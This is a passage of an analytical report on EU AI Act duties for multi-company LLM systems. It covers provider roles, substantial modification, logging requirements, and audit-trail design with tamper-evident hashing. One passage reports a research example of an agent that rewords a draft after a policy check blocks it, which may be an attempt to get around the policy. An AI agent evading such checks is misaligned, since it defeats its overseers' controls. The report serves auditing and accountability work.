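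The Commission may have chosen compute because it is fairly easy to measure. But compute poorly predicts how much the model's behavior will change for the hotel's guests, since a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's biases and risks. Orrick points out that the guidelines don't specify who must update the model's documentation after a modification below the threshold. By implication, the original provider must, though it may not know about the change. The guidelines also don't specify whether several small modifications count together.

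The two tests can therefore give opposite results. A company that extensively retrained a model to write better poetry could become a model provider without having a high-risk system. The hotel's manager would have created a high-risk system but would not have become a model provider.

### What the first provider must hand over

The hotel can't document a router that it has never seen inside, so it needs help from the platform operator. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official online copy of the provision, marks the passages that changed in July 2026. When another company becomes the provider in one of the three ways, the first provider stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate closely with the new one. The amendment added a list of what this includes, where relevant:

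- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's duties;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

For the recruiting template, the operator might have to explain how its router rates difficulty, disclose that the small model tends to miss details in long CVs, and let the hotel run test applications through both models. The hotel learned far less than this about the refund assistant.

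However, the first provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A single line in the operator's terms, such as "not for recruitment or other high-risk uses", might be enough. Schnurr notes that the Act doesn't settle what form such a restriction must take, where it must appear, or whether the company must back it up with technical safeguards.

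The Commission's draft guidelines also take a strict view of when the first provider's own system is already high-risk. If a company presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the company's examples or advertising promoted them. For example, an operator that banned recruitment in its terms but pictured a recruiter on its home page might count as the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

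Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party whose AI system, model, tool, service or component it uses. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The amended text adds AI models, which the 2024 text didn't mention by name. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) stresses that this duty extends to companies that merely supply inputs, which are outside the Act's usual roles for high-risk systems.

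The hotel could use this agreement to require a record of every routing decision, a copy of the operator's added instructions, and notice before a model changes. Article 25 does not explicitly require any of these, so a hotel with little bargaining power may get a much vaguer document. The AI Office may publish template terms for such agreements, but companies won't have to use them.

Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need the written agreement, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The developers of vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source router, wouldn't need a contract with everyone who downloads it. A platform operator that ran the same software as a paid service would probably need a contract with the hotel, because it would be supplying a service rather than making a tool public.

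Schnurr found that the first provider can opt out of its duty to cooperate under Article 25(2), but that Article 25(4) contains no such exception for suppliers. An operator that bans recruitment might therefore owe the hotel nothing as the first provider and still have to sign an agreement as a component supplier. It would be odd to make a company help with a use it has forbidden. But if the opt-out covers both duties, the hotel can't comply with the Act and has to find another operator.

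The Act also doesn't appear to require the hotel to tell the operator or the developer that it has changed the system's purpose. Schnurr adds that companies selling access through an API may find it difficult or impossible to monitor every customer's use. The developer might replace its small model without knowing that it had been scoring applicants.

### Several components, one system

The hotel might argue that its recruiting software is several systems, because the router only classifies text, one model summarises CVs, and another assigns the scores. appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* describes how companies struggle to decide whether a feature is its own system or part of a larger one, particularly when the software is modular and relies on other companies' models.

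The hotel's argument would fail under the Commission's draft. The draft would treat several AI systems that form part of a more complex one as a single system for high-risk classification if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Modules that might be exempt on their own would lose the exemption. The draft extends this to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose".

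An exception covers procedural or preparatory functions that are separable and don't feed or structure the outputs that influence a case. A component that detects whether a CV is in French or German might qualify. A router that sent some applicants to a more thorough model with a long template and others to a cheaper one with a short template almost certainly wouldn't, because an applicant's score could depend on the router's choice.

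BSA, a trade association for software companies, objects to both parts of the draft. It argues that the Act exempts systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, and that the Commission would "gut" this risk-based approach by looking at the whole configuration. It also complains that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk whenever their makers hadn't prevented a potential high-risk use.

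BSA has the stronger argument about general-purpose systems, since nearly every capable model could rank job applicants, and a rule covering nearly all of them would no longer separate high risks from low ones. Its objection to assessing components together is weaker. In the refund case, the router and the short template each seemed acceptable until they worked together. If regulators judged components one at a time, a company could avoid the rules by dividing its software into enough pieces.

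The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a web page for companies, gave 23 July as the deadline for comments, with formal adoption to follow. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version. Even a final version wouldn't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

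The Commission has also promised separate guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both as planned work, and they appear to be still in preparation. It also lists a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, which only recently opened for public comment, with a deadline of 15 January 2027, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

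### A hospital's chain of systems

Treating linked components as one system settles whether the rules apply, but it doesn't settle who must follow them. Schnurr illustrates this with a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors:

| System | What it does | What it takes from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk before surgery | Nothing |
| B | Suggests doses of anaesthetic | A's risk rating |
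| C | Warns when a patient deteriorates on the ward | A's risk class, which sets how sensitive the alarm is |
| D | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | C's estimate of deterioration |

The vendor of A releases an update, based on more recent patients, that makes A more accurate for elderly people. The update probably isn't a substantial modification, because the vendor had announced this kind of change in its original assessment. But the vendors of B and C tested their systems with A's old scores.

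Suppose C uses its most sensitive alarm for any patient with a risk score of at least 0.20. A patient who would have scored 0.22 before the update now scores 0.17. The new score may well be the better estimate, but C's vendor chose 0.20 when A's scores ran higher. The patient therefore gets a less sensitive alarm even though nobody has changed C, and nurses may learn too late that she is getting worse.

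Schnurr asks how regulators could locate the modification in such a chain, and how they should divide responsibility between the vendors and whoever connected the systems. The hospital seems best placed to take at least part of the responsibility, because only the hospital knows that all four systems are connected. Regulators could reasonably require it to retest the chain after an update, but A's vendor would have to announce the update and C's vendor would have to disclose the 0.20 threshold. The written agreements under Article 25(4) could require both if each vendor knew which other systems depended on its own.

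### Agents that find their own purpose

Article 25 assumes that somebody decides what a system is for. Schnurr doubts that it suits a general-purpose agent which a company connects to all its internal software and which then starts doing high-risk work nobody planned.

Suppose a hotel manager tells such an agent, "We need a night receptionist by Friday. Please sort it out." The agent finds 300 applications in a shared mailbox and writes instructions telling a subagent to score each one from 1 to 10. These instructions are practically the same as the template that made the hotel a provider, but no person wrote them, and the manager may never see them.

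One answer is that the manager supplied the purpose, because filling a vacancy involves choosing between applicants. That argument is reasonable for a direct request but weaker if he had asked the agent to clear the mailbox. Another answer is that the agent's provider could be responsible, because it sold a tool for every kind of office work without excluding recruitment. The Commission's draft tends to support the second answer, so BSA's complaint about general-purpose systems matters more for agents than for the hotel's simple assistant. The draft's rule for linked actions doesn't settle the question, because it still depends on an intended purpose.

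### When does an update create a new system?

After the hotel has assessed its recruiting system, any substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. If another company makes such a modification, that company becomes the provider.

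Schnurr describes a retailer that buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department later uses the software to choose employees for promotion, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the original assessment didn't cover these changes, together they probably count as a substantial modification, and the retailer becomes the provider.

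Schnurr then looks at smaller changes, like those in an orchestration layer. The retailer might adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer version and significantly change the system's accuracy. Both changes can alter the risk to applicants, but the Act doesn't make clear whether either is substantial. Schnurr's proposed list of changes for regulators to consider includes "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities", along with new tools and altered filters.

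A provider can reduce the uncertainty by describing expected changes in advance. For a router, the hotel might list every model the operator may use, every approved template, and the tests a new model must pass before it scores a real applicant. A switch from one listed model to another would then be part of the assessed system. This would be difficult with Microsoft's router, which added new models to the default pool without customers having to redeploy, unless the customer restricted it to a fixed set of models.

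Schnurr recommends exempting routine updates from the rules, perhaps with a periodic check for small changes that add up. His paper belongs to a CERRE series that received support or input from companies that would benefit from lenient rules, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though he takes sole responsibility for its content. The periodic check is still a good idea. If ten successive prompt edits each wrongly rejected another 0.5 percent of qualified applicants, together they would reject an extra 5 percent, even though no single edit would look serious.

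### What must the logs contain?

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep them, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

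Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help to identify when the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification. The logs must also help the provider monitor the system after its release and the deployer monitor its operation. The Act sets out these purposes but, for most high-risk systems, doesn't list particular fields that the logs must contain.

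The EU AI Act specifies what logs must contain for only one category, systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The legislators could have also listed the prompt, the model version and the routing decision for other systems, but they didn't. A provider could therefore argue that it only has to record when its system ran, what it recommended and whether there was an error.

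The opposing argument is based on what the logs are for. If the hotel's recruiting system can send an applicant to either of two templates, one of which wrongly penalises career breaks, a log that omits the template doesn't identify the risky situations. If a log looks the same before and after a change of model, nobody can use it to spot a possible substantial modification. This reading seems better for systems with a router, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

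| Item | Does Article 12 name it? | Why a provider may still have to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished prompt sent to the model | No | It may contain the error that put an applicant at risk |
| Model version | No | A change of version may be a substantial modification |
| Routing decision | No | It determines which model and template affected the applicant |

The Act's documentation rules fill part of the gap. A provider's technical documentation must describe the system's architecture, how its software components feed into one another, which third-party systems or tools the provider used, and what changes the provider made over time. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after it places the system on the market or puts it into service. An auditor could learn from it that the hotel had two templates in March, but not which one the router had picked for a particular applicant,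 unless the log recorded that.

The phrase about control causes a more serious problem when several companies share the work. The hotel is now both provider and deployer of the recruiting system, so both logging duties fall on it. But the routing log is on the operator's servers, outside the hotel's control, and the operator is no longer the provider. If the written agreement doesn't mention logs, perhaps neither company has a duty to keep the routing log. The hotel's system must still be able to record the events Article 12 requires. The safest solution is for the operator to send each routing decision back with the answer, so that the hotel can store both.

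The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Derek Mobley's case against Workday, whose software allegedly screened out his job applications, was already in court in 2024, and its next major hearing is in March 2027. If a hotel rejected an applicant in January 2028, deleted the log in July, and was sued in September, the applicant would find only the general documentation. The hotel would have kept the log for the minimum period, but the period must also suit the system's purpose. Employment disputes often take longer than six months to reach a lawyer, and product liability claims can arise even later.

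### The missing standard and the new dates

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have been developing a technical standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. It covers logging capabilities and requirements, and a common structure for the logged information. It reached the draft international standard stage in 2025.

Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had published only one such standard, on quality management, and that the rest were still in development. Until the logging draft becomes a harmonised standard, a company that adopts it can get useful engineering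 advice from it but no legal presumption of compliance.

The delay is one reason for the new dates. The European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then another in August. The rules for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for systems under product safety law from 2 August 2027. In the July 2026 amendments, the EU postponed both:

| Kind of system | Rules apply from | Example |
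|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of a purpose listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | The hotel's recruiting system |
| High-risk because of EU product safety law | 2 August 2028 | The hospital's medical devices |

Orrick adds that a listed system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them. A company that launches its recruiting software in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging rules for years by not substantially modifying it. This would give the company a reason to keep a faulty prompt if replacing it might count as a substantial modification.

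### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for organisations that build their own agents or buy them from others. Its four main recommendations are to limit risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

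The EU's rules depend largely on a system's purpose, while Singapore's framework puts more weight on what an agent can do. An organisation should ask, for example, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. It should then restrict the agent's tools and permissions accordingly. This handles the case of the night receptionist better than Article 25 does, because the hotel would notice before connecting the agent that it could open job applications. The hotel could then block that folder or require a manager's approval, and nobody would have to decide afterwards who had given the agent its purpose.

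The framework advises organisations to divide responsibilities among their own staff and with outside companies, such as model developers and tool suppliers. Contracts are one way to do this, as they are under Article 25(4). But an operator in Singapore can decline to sign one without breaching the framework, and the hotel has no equivalent of the EU right to documentation and technical access from the first provider.

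Singapore's advice on records is also more selective. It advises organisations to decide what to monitor and to give priority to high-risk actions, such as database changes or payments. It also advises them to give agents identities, so that someone can trace an action to a particular agent and to the person or department responsible for it. Singapore sets no compulsory list of fields and no legal minimum for how long to keep records, like the EU's six months.

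Prioritizing actions is sensible when an agent produces thousands of log entries an hour. It would work well for an agent that cancelled the booking itself, since the cancellation changes a database. But the refund assistant only wrote a sentence, and the guest cancelled the booking. A hotel that followed the advice narrowly could fully record the cancellation without recording the template that led to it.

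## What must be recorded to reconstruct an output?

An auditor needs two records to reconstruct the reply about the refund. The first is a trace of the guest's request, which lists each step the software took in the few seconds before the reply. The second is a history of the system, which lists changes to templates, settings and models over months, and who approved them. Software can write nearly all of the trace, but people have to supply part of the history because only they know why they approved each change.

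### Why one record isn't enough

Suppose the guest asked his question on 3 November, and the history contains these entries:

| Date | Change | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The hotel starts using version 2 of its short refund template, which begins with a reminder that it covers only refundable bookings | Reservations manager |
| 9 September | A hotel employee starts a trial of version 3, which lacks the reminder, on half of the questions that get the short template | None recorded |
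| 20 October | An engineer at the platform operator lowers the router's threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 to cut costs | Operator's product manager |

The auditor couldn't tell from the history alone which template the guest got. A question that scored 0.78 would have gone to the large model with the long template, and one that scored 0.83 might have got either version of the short template. The trace would show that the question scored 0.83 and got version 3 of the short template. But it wouldn't show that nobody had approved version 3, or that the same question would have gone to the large model two weeks earlier.

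The two records have to share identifiers. If the trace contains only the name "refund-short", the auditor can't tell which version in the history was used. Timestamps don't help, because both versions were in use on 3 November.

Chaturvedi and colleagues explain why a company needs to keep a history even if it documents its system carefully at launch. Developers and their customers keep changing prompts and other inputs after release, so a regulator may inspect a different system from the one that runs a week later. They also treat the choice of a threshold as an accountability decision and recommend recording the reason for it. Their example is a threshold for flagging answers that lack support in a source, but the argument applies equally to routing. The guest's lawyer, for instance, would want to know that the operator lowered the threshold to cut costs.

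### The trace of one request

The table shows what a fairly complete trace of the refund question might contain. No law requires such a record for this assistant, so the hotel would have to ask for it in its contract with the operator.

| Field | Entry for the guest's request | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Request and time | Request 7F3A, 3 November, 14:02:11 | Operator |
| Router's inputs | The question and the booking record | Operator |
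| Score and threshold | 0.83, against a threshold of 0.80 | Operator |
| Rules | "Non-refundable booking" failed; "Simple refund question" matched | Operator |
| Requested model | "small-latest" | Operator |
| Actual model | "small-2026-09-30" | Developer |
| Finished prompt | The full text sent to the developer | Operator |
| Source of each part | Style line, version 12: operator; short template, version 3: hotel; booking details: hotel; question: guest | Operator |
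| Developer's own instructions | Not disclosed | Developer |
| Retrieved documents | Booking record 88213, as it stood at 14:02 | Hotel |
| Tool definitions and results | No tools offered or called | Operator |
| Settings | Randomness 0.7, limit of 120 tokens, reasoning mode off | Operator |
| Filter decisions | Offensive content: passed | Operator |
| Retries, fallbacks and cached answers | None | Operator |
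| Parent call | None; the request came from the hotel's website | Operator |
| Reply | The full text, and the time the website displayed it | Operator and hotel |

The requested and actual models need separate fields because a name like "small-latest" can refer to a different model each month. A log with only the requested name would not show a switch like DeepSeek's.

The rules that failed are also worth recording. An auditor who saw that "Non-refundable booking" had failed for a record marked "NR" would probably find the gap in the operator's rules within minutes.

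The operator should save the exact text it sent, even if it has the template and the guest's details, because the software that joins them may trim long passages or replace the hotel's instructions with the operator's. Labelling each part with its source shows, for example, that the three-sentence limit came from the operator.

Retrieved documents can change after the model replies. If the hotel's staff replaced "NR" with "non-refundable" after the complaint, an auditor who opened the booking record would wonder how the model had missed it. Ahn and Kim's assistant for questions about Korean companies addresses this by storing a checksum for each source file and for the text extracted from it. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. It can reveal an edit but can't restore the old text, so the hotel would have to keep the earlier version too.

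Ahn and Kim's trace also includes the state of each source, such as live, local, fallback or error. This lets an auditor tell an answer based on today's company filing from one based on a stored copy that the software used because the connection failed.

Several entries in the refund trace are "none", and the software should write that word rather than leave the field blank, because a blank under "fallbacks" could mean either that the small model answered on the first attempt or that the operator's software doesn't record fallbacks. Nian and colleagues consider this ambiguity an unsolved measurement problem and suggest that software might mark the start and end of each phase.

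The parent field matters most when agents write instructions for other agents. Suppose the hotel manager's agent has a subagent score the 300 applicants for night receptionist. The record of each scoring call should include the identifier of the lead agent's call, which should be traceable to the manager's request. Otherwise an auditor would find 300 prompts for scoring job applicants and no indication of who wanted the scores.

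### Five conditions for an audit

A long list of fields can still omit the one that matters. Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict an auditor has to reach, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding that it complied with a stated policy or violated it, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the protection against tampering with the evidence. Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the record:

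| Dimension | Auditor's question | What the refund case requires |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The finished prompt and the reply, as well as the fact that a call took place |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The routing decision, the filter result and any retry or fallback |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The template version, to compare with the approvals |
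| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | A link from the reply to the router, the template and the companies behind them |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against unnoticed changes |

The paper proposes two measures for each dimension. For action recoverability, they are coverage, the share of required actions that the log lists, and fidelity, the share of necessary details it preserves for those actions. Suppose the refund reply involved five actions that the operator should record. A log that lists all five but preserves only half the necessary details for each has 100 percent coverage and 50 percent fidelity. A log that lists only three of the five, but in full, has 60 percent coverage and 100 percent fidelity. Both measures are needed because a company that advertised only its coverage could make the first log look complete.

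Lifecycle coverage means recording the events around the main action. In Nian and colleagues' example, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier draft, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the second version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the policy. The hotel assistant's log could have the same gap if a filter blocked one reply and the software kept trying until another passed.

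The five dimensions depend on one another. If someone could have altered the log, good scores on the other four mean little. If the log omits an action, nobody can check whether that action followed policy. Responsibility needs separate evidence, because an auditor may be able to prove that a reply broke a rule but not trace the instruction behind it.

The paper's main formal result concerns policy checkability. A policy π has a set of required fields Fπ, and L is the log. If some required field is missing from every entry that could help to decide the policy, then

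π(L) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means that an auditor can't tell from the log whether the system complied. Suppose the hotel requires replies to guests to use an approved template version, and version 2 is approved but version 3 isn't. The operator's log has 20 entries for each of a million requests, but every entry gives the template's name without its version. An auditor with all 20 million entries couldn't decide whether the reply to this guest broke the rule, and more entries of the same kind wouldn't help.

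Nian and colleagues admit that this result isn't deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable policy. It is useful mainly as a warning to start from the rules when designing logs. The operator should ask which rules its customers will want to check, list the fields each rule needs, and test whether the log contains them.

Operators also have good reason to save finished prompts, not just labels, because the full text can make up for some fields that nobody thought to record. If the operator had kept the full text here, the auditor could see that the reminder about refundable bookings was missing and identify version 3 without a version number.

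The framework has limits that matter for the refund case. It covers structural policies, such as "a person must approve this tool call", which a program can check from fields in the log. It doesn't yet cover rules like "don't mislead guests", so a log could pass every automatic check and still record a false promise. Nian and colleagues also don't say how high each score should be, and they haven't fully audited a deployed system.

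The paper's evidence that current software falls short is indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most findings concern tools that accept unchecked input from a model, rather than missing log entries. Insecure software probably keeps unreliable records too, but the scan didn't measure that. The paper's comparison of earlier tools and frameworks is more relevant, because it found that they most often neglect lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity.

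### Approvals and changes across companies

To keep a system's history, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single dated record of both approvals and technical changes. Software would add an entry when someone deploys a model or changes a prompt template, a setting, a retrieval source or the group of users who can reach the system. People would add entries for their own decisions, including approvals, formal statements about matters such as licences, and waivers, which permit a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose.

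Each decision entry names the person who made the decision and gives the reason, what it applies to and any conditions. In the hotel example, the reservations manager approved version 2 only for refundable bookings, so using it for the guest with the "NR" booking would also have exceeded the approval. A record that contained only "approved" would not show that limit.

Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters later decide that the recommended mortgage is unsuitable. Investigators need to know which model version and prompt templates were active, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many companies, that information is scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and emails. If the bank kept an audit trail, it could retrieve the information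 with one search. It would still have to interview staff and study the conversation to learn why this customer got bad advice, because the trail shows the order of events but not their causes.

All entries share a small set of fields, including the time, the actor, the kind of event and the identifiers of the model and deployment. An industry can add its own requirements. For example, a profile for high-risk systems might require an approval before any deployment. A similar rule for templates would let the hotel's software flag version 3 on 9 September, nearly two months before the guest asked his question.

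The hotel and the operator may not want to share their full records with each other. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish signed pointers to particular entries. A pointer contains an entry's location and identifier, and a few non-sensitive details such as a model version. The hotel's history could then include a pointer to the operator's threshold change of 20 October. An auditor with permission could follow it to the full entry, while the operator kept its other customers' settings private. The pointer would let the auditor check that the entry hadn't changed, but the operator would still have to tell the hotel about the threshold change.

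The researchers built a small open-source Python library to demonstrate the idea. Engineers can attach it to model training with a few lines of code, and managers can record approvals through a simple command-line program. This shows that recording is technically easy, but busy managers may not write useful reasons, and a trail full of entries like "looks fine" would be of little help to the hotel.

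Nian and colleagues object that this trail follows the life of a model, from training to monitoring, rather than the steps of a running agent. The objection is mostly fair. Ojewale and colleagues do include entries for individual requests and for filters that block something, but no events for subagent calls or fallbacks, so their design suits the history much better than the trace.

### What OpenTelemetry records

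The three companies in the refund case could all keep good traces and still be unable to combine them if they used different names for the same field. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common names and formats for the records software produces as it runs. Its conventions for generative AI cover calls to models, agents and tools.

The basic unit is a span, which describes one operation. A span has its own identifier and normally the identifier of the operation that started it, and all the spans for one request share a trace identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the resulting tree for a coding assistant, with the agent at the top and a branch for each model call and tool call. For the hotel's search for a receptionist, the tree might look like this:

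- Lead agent receives the manager's request
  - Model call: plan the task
  - Tool call: search the shared mailbox
  - Subagent: score applicant 1
    - Model call: read the CV and assign a score
  - Subagent: score applicant 2
    - Model call: read the CV and assign a score

The tree continues across companies only if each company's software passes the trace identifier to the next. If the hotel's website doesn't send one to the operator, the two companies' logs will contain separate trees, and someone will have to match them by time and text.

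OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specify which fields software should fill in. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* gives a longer list of field names. Together they cover much of the refund trace, but not the router:

| Item | Is there a standard field? | Does software record it by default? |
|---|---|---|
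| Requested and actual model | Yes | Yes, where available |
| Randomness and length limit | Yes | Yes, where available |
| Agent's name and version | Yes | Yes, where available |
| System prompt, messages and reply | Yes | No |
| Retrieved documents | Yes, with an identifier and a relevance score for each | No |
| Tool definitions, inputs and results | Yes | No |
| Template version | No, only the prompt's name | No |
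| Router's score, threshold and rule | No | No |
| Fallback | No | No |

Companies can add their own fields for the missing items, but if each uses a different name for the router's threshold, an auditor comparing several products will have to translate between the names.

The defaults are a bigger problem for audits. Software that follows the conventions shouldn't save instructions, messages or replies unless someone turns this on, because the text may be sensitive and is often large. If the operator installed OpenTelemetry and changed nothing, its log would show that the small model had answered and how many tokens it used, but not the short template, the guest's question or the promise of a refund.

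The conventions offer two alternatives. The operator can save the text inside the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference to it in the span. The conventions recommend the first mainly for systems that produce manageable amounts of data and raise no privacy difficulties. For systems with many real users, the separate store is better because the operator can let engineers study delays and errors without giving them access to guests' conversations.

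Companies also commonly keep traces for only a sample of requests. If the operator kept one in ten, it would have a 90 percent chance of having no trace of the disputed reply. Sampling is fine for finding slow servers but unsuitable for answering a complaint about one conversation. OpenTelemetry recommends that software that uploads text to a separate store do so whether or not the trace is in the sample, so the prompt could be kept even if the rest of the trace wasn't.

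The conventions are still changing. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. They now include operations for planning and memory, but a span appears only if the software produces it. Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, which sells software for routing requests to models, recommends adopting the conventions and tracking their version. This is sensible advice for auditors too, since a field name in a log from March may have a different meaning, or none, by December.

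### Making changes to a log detectable

After the guest complains, the operator might be tempted to edit the threshold in its log. Hash chaining can make such an edit visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same value. Each log entry gets a hash that also depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

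Here H is the hash function, recordᵢ is the current entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ means joining the two before hashing. Ojewale and colleagues use the standard function SHA-256 and start the chain with the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash.

Suppose entry 1 is the threshold change, entry 2 is the routing decision for the guest, and entry 3 is the reply. If someone changes the score in entry 2 from 0.83 to 0.93, the entry no longer matches h₂. They can compute a new h₂, but then h₃ is wrong because it depended on the old h₂. An auditor checks the log by recomputing every hash from the start to find the first mismatch.

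However, a person who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash, or delete the last few entries, which leaves a shorter chain with no mismatch. The auditor therefore also needs a trustworthy copy of the latest hash. Ojewale and colleagues state that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but that claim is too strong without such a copy.

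Digital signatures help against some attackers. The operator signs entries with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signatures. An employee or intruder without the secret key can't produce a convincing replacement. Nian and colleagues put signed records at the top of their scale for evidence integrity:

| Level | Protection | What it prevents or reveals |
|---|---|---|
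| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Append-only storage | Prevents deletion or reordering of entries |
| 2 | Hash chain | Reveals a changed entry through the hashes that follow it |
| 3 | Signatures | Let outsiders check the record without relying on the original system |

The scale helps compare products, but in a dispute between the hotel and the operator, the operator holds the secret key, so it could rewrite its log, recompute the chain and sign the new version.

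Outside anchoring addresses this. The operator regularly gives its latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as a timestamping service or the hotel. A SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes and doesn't disclose the log's contents. If the operator sent the hotel a hash every midnight, it couldn't change any entry from before the last midnight without contradicting the hotel's copy. It could still edit entries made since then, so hourly anchors would be safer, and sending a hash with every reply would be safer still.

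None of these methods reveals an event that the software never logged. If the operator's engineer changed the threshold through a tool that doesn't write to the log, the chain would still be intact without any record of the change. The methods also protect entries whether or not they are true. If the software wrote "small-latest" in the field for the actual model, a signature would prove only that the operator had recorded that value and that nobody without the operator's key had changed it.

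Signing a log today also can't show that it was accurate yesterday, as Nian and colleagues point out. If an operator starts signing its records after the guest complains, the signature adds little credibility to the disputed entry.

Comparing separate records can expose some omissions. If the developer billed the operator for 10,412 calls on 3 November and the operator's log contains 10,398, 14 calls are missing from the log. The reply in the operator's log should also match the hotel's chat transcript. These comparisons work best when the companies have opposing interests, as a supplier and its customer usually do over a bill.

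### What recording costs

The measured delay from recording is small. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a tool that some of them helped to develop. Aegis intercepts an agent's tool call before it runs, extracts the text, sends it to a checking service, looks for signs of risk and applies the company's policies. It also produces signed, hash-chained records. Of 1,000 consecutive interceptions, 95 percent took no more than 14.7 milliseconds and 99 percent no more than 23.1.

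A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so 8.3 milliseconds adds less than 1 percent even to the fastest response. An agent that made 200 tool calls in a row would lose roughly 1.7 seconds, which a person would hardly notice in a task that takes several minutes.

The test doesn't establish how much recording would slow the hotel's assistant, though. Aegis records tool calls, and the refund reply involved none, so the tested setup would have recorded nothing about it. The test also ran interceptions one after another, so it gives little indication of the delay when thousands of requests arrive at once. The measured time excludes any wait for a person to approve a risky call. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on their own tools and that independent replication would strengthen the case. Still, much of the measured work is checking rather than recording, so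 saving only the router's score and the finished prompt should usually be faster.

Storage is cheap for a simple chatbot. Suppose each request produces 20 kilobytes of text and other data, and the hotel's guests ask 10,000 questions a day. The log grows by 200 megabytes a day, or 73 gigabytes a year. At an assumed price of €0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing a full year's log would cost about €1.50 a month. An operator with 1,000 customers of this size would pay about €1,500 a month for storage, compared with €100,000 a day for models if each answer cost one cent to generate.

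The sum omits the more expensive parts, such as making the log searchable, protecting it and paying people to examine it. Ojewale and colleagues warn that a busy system can produce millions of records, so auditors need software to summarise them and flag unusual events. Long prompts may also exceed the size limits of the services that companies use to collect traces, according to OpenTelemetry.

Agents need much more space, because the software usually sends the whole conversation to the model again at each step. If an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the 50 prompts together contain

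2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens

Only 100,000 of these tokens are new. The operator can save each piece of text once and list the pieces in order in each call's record, which cuts storage by a factor of about 25. It should also keep a hash of each finished prompt. An auditor can then reassemble the pieces and use the hash to confirm that the result is exactly what the model received.

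The hotel could store less data by keeping full prompts only for questions about money or safety. But if the router decides which questions those are, its mistakes will affect the log as well as the reply. If it mistook a refund question for small talk, the guest would probably get a poor answer, and the log wouldn't contain the full prompt needed to investigate it.

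## Can the records show which component caused the output?

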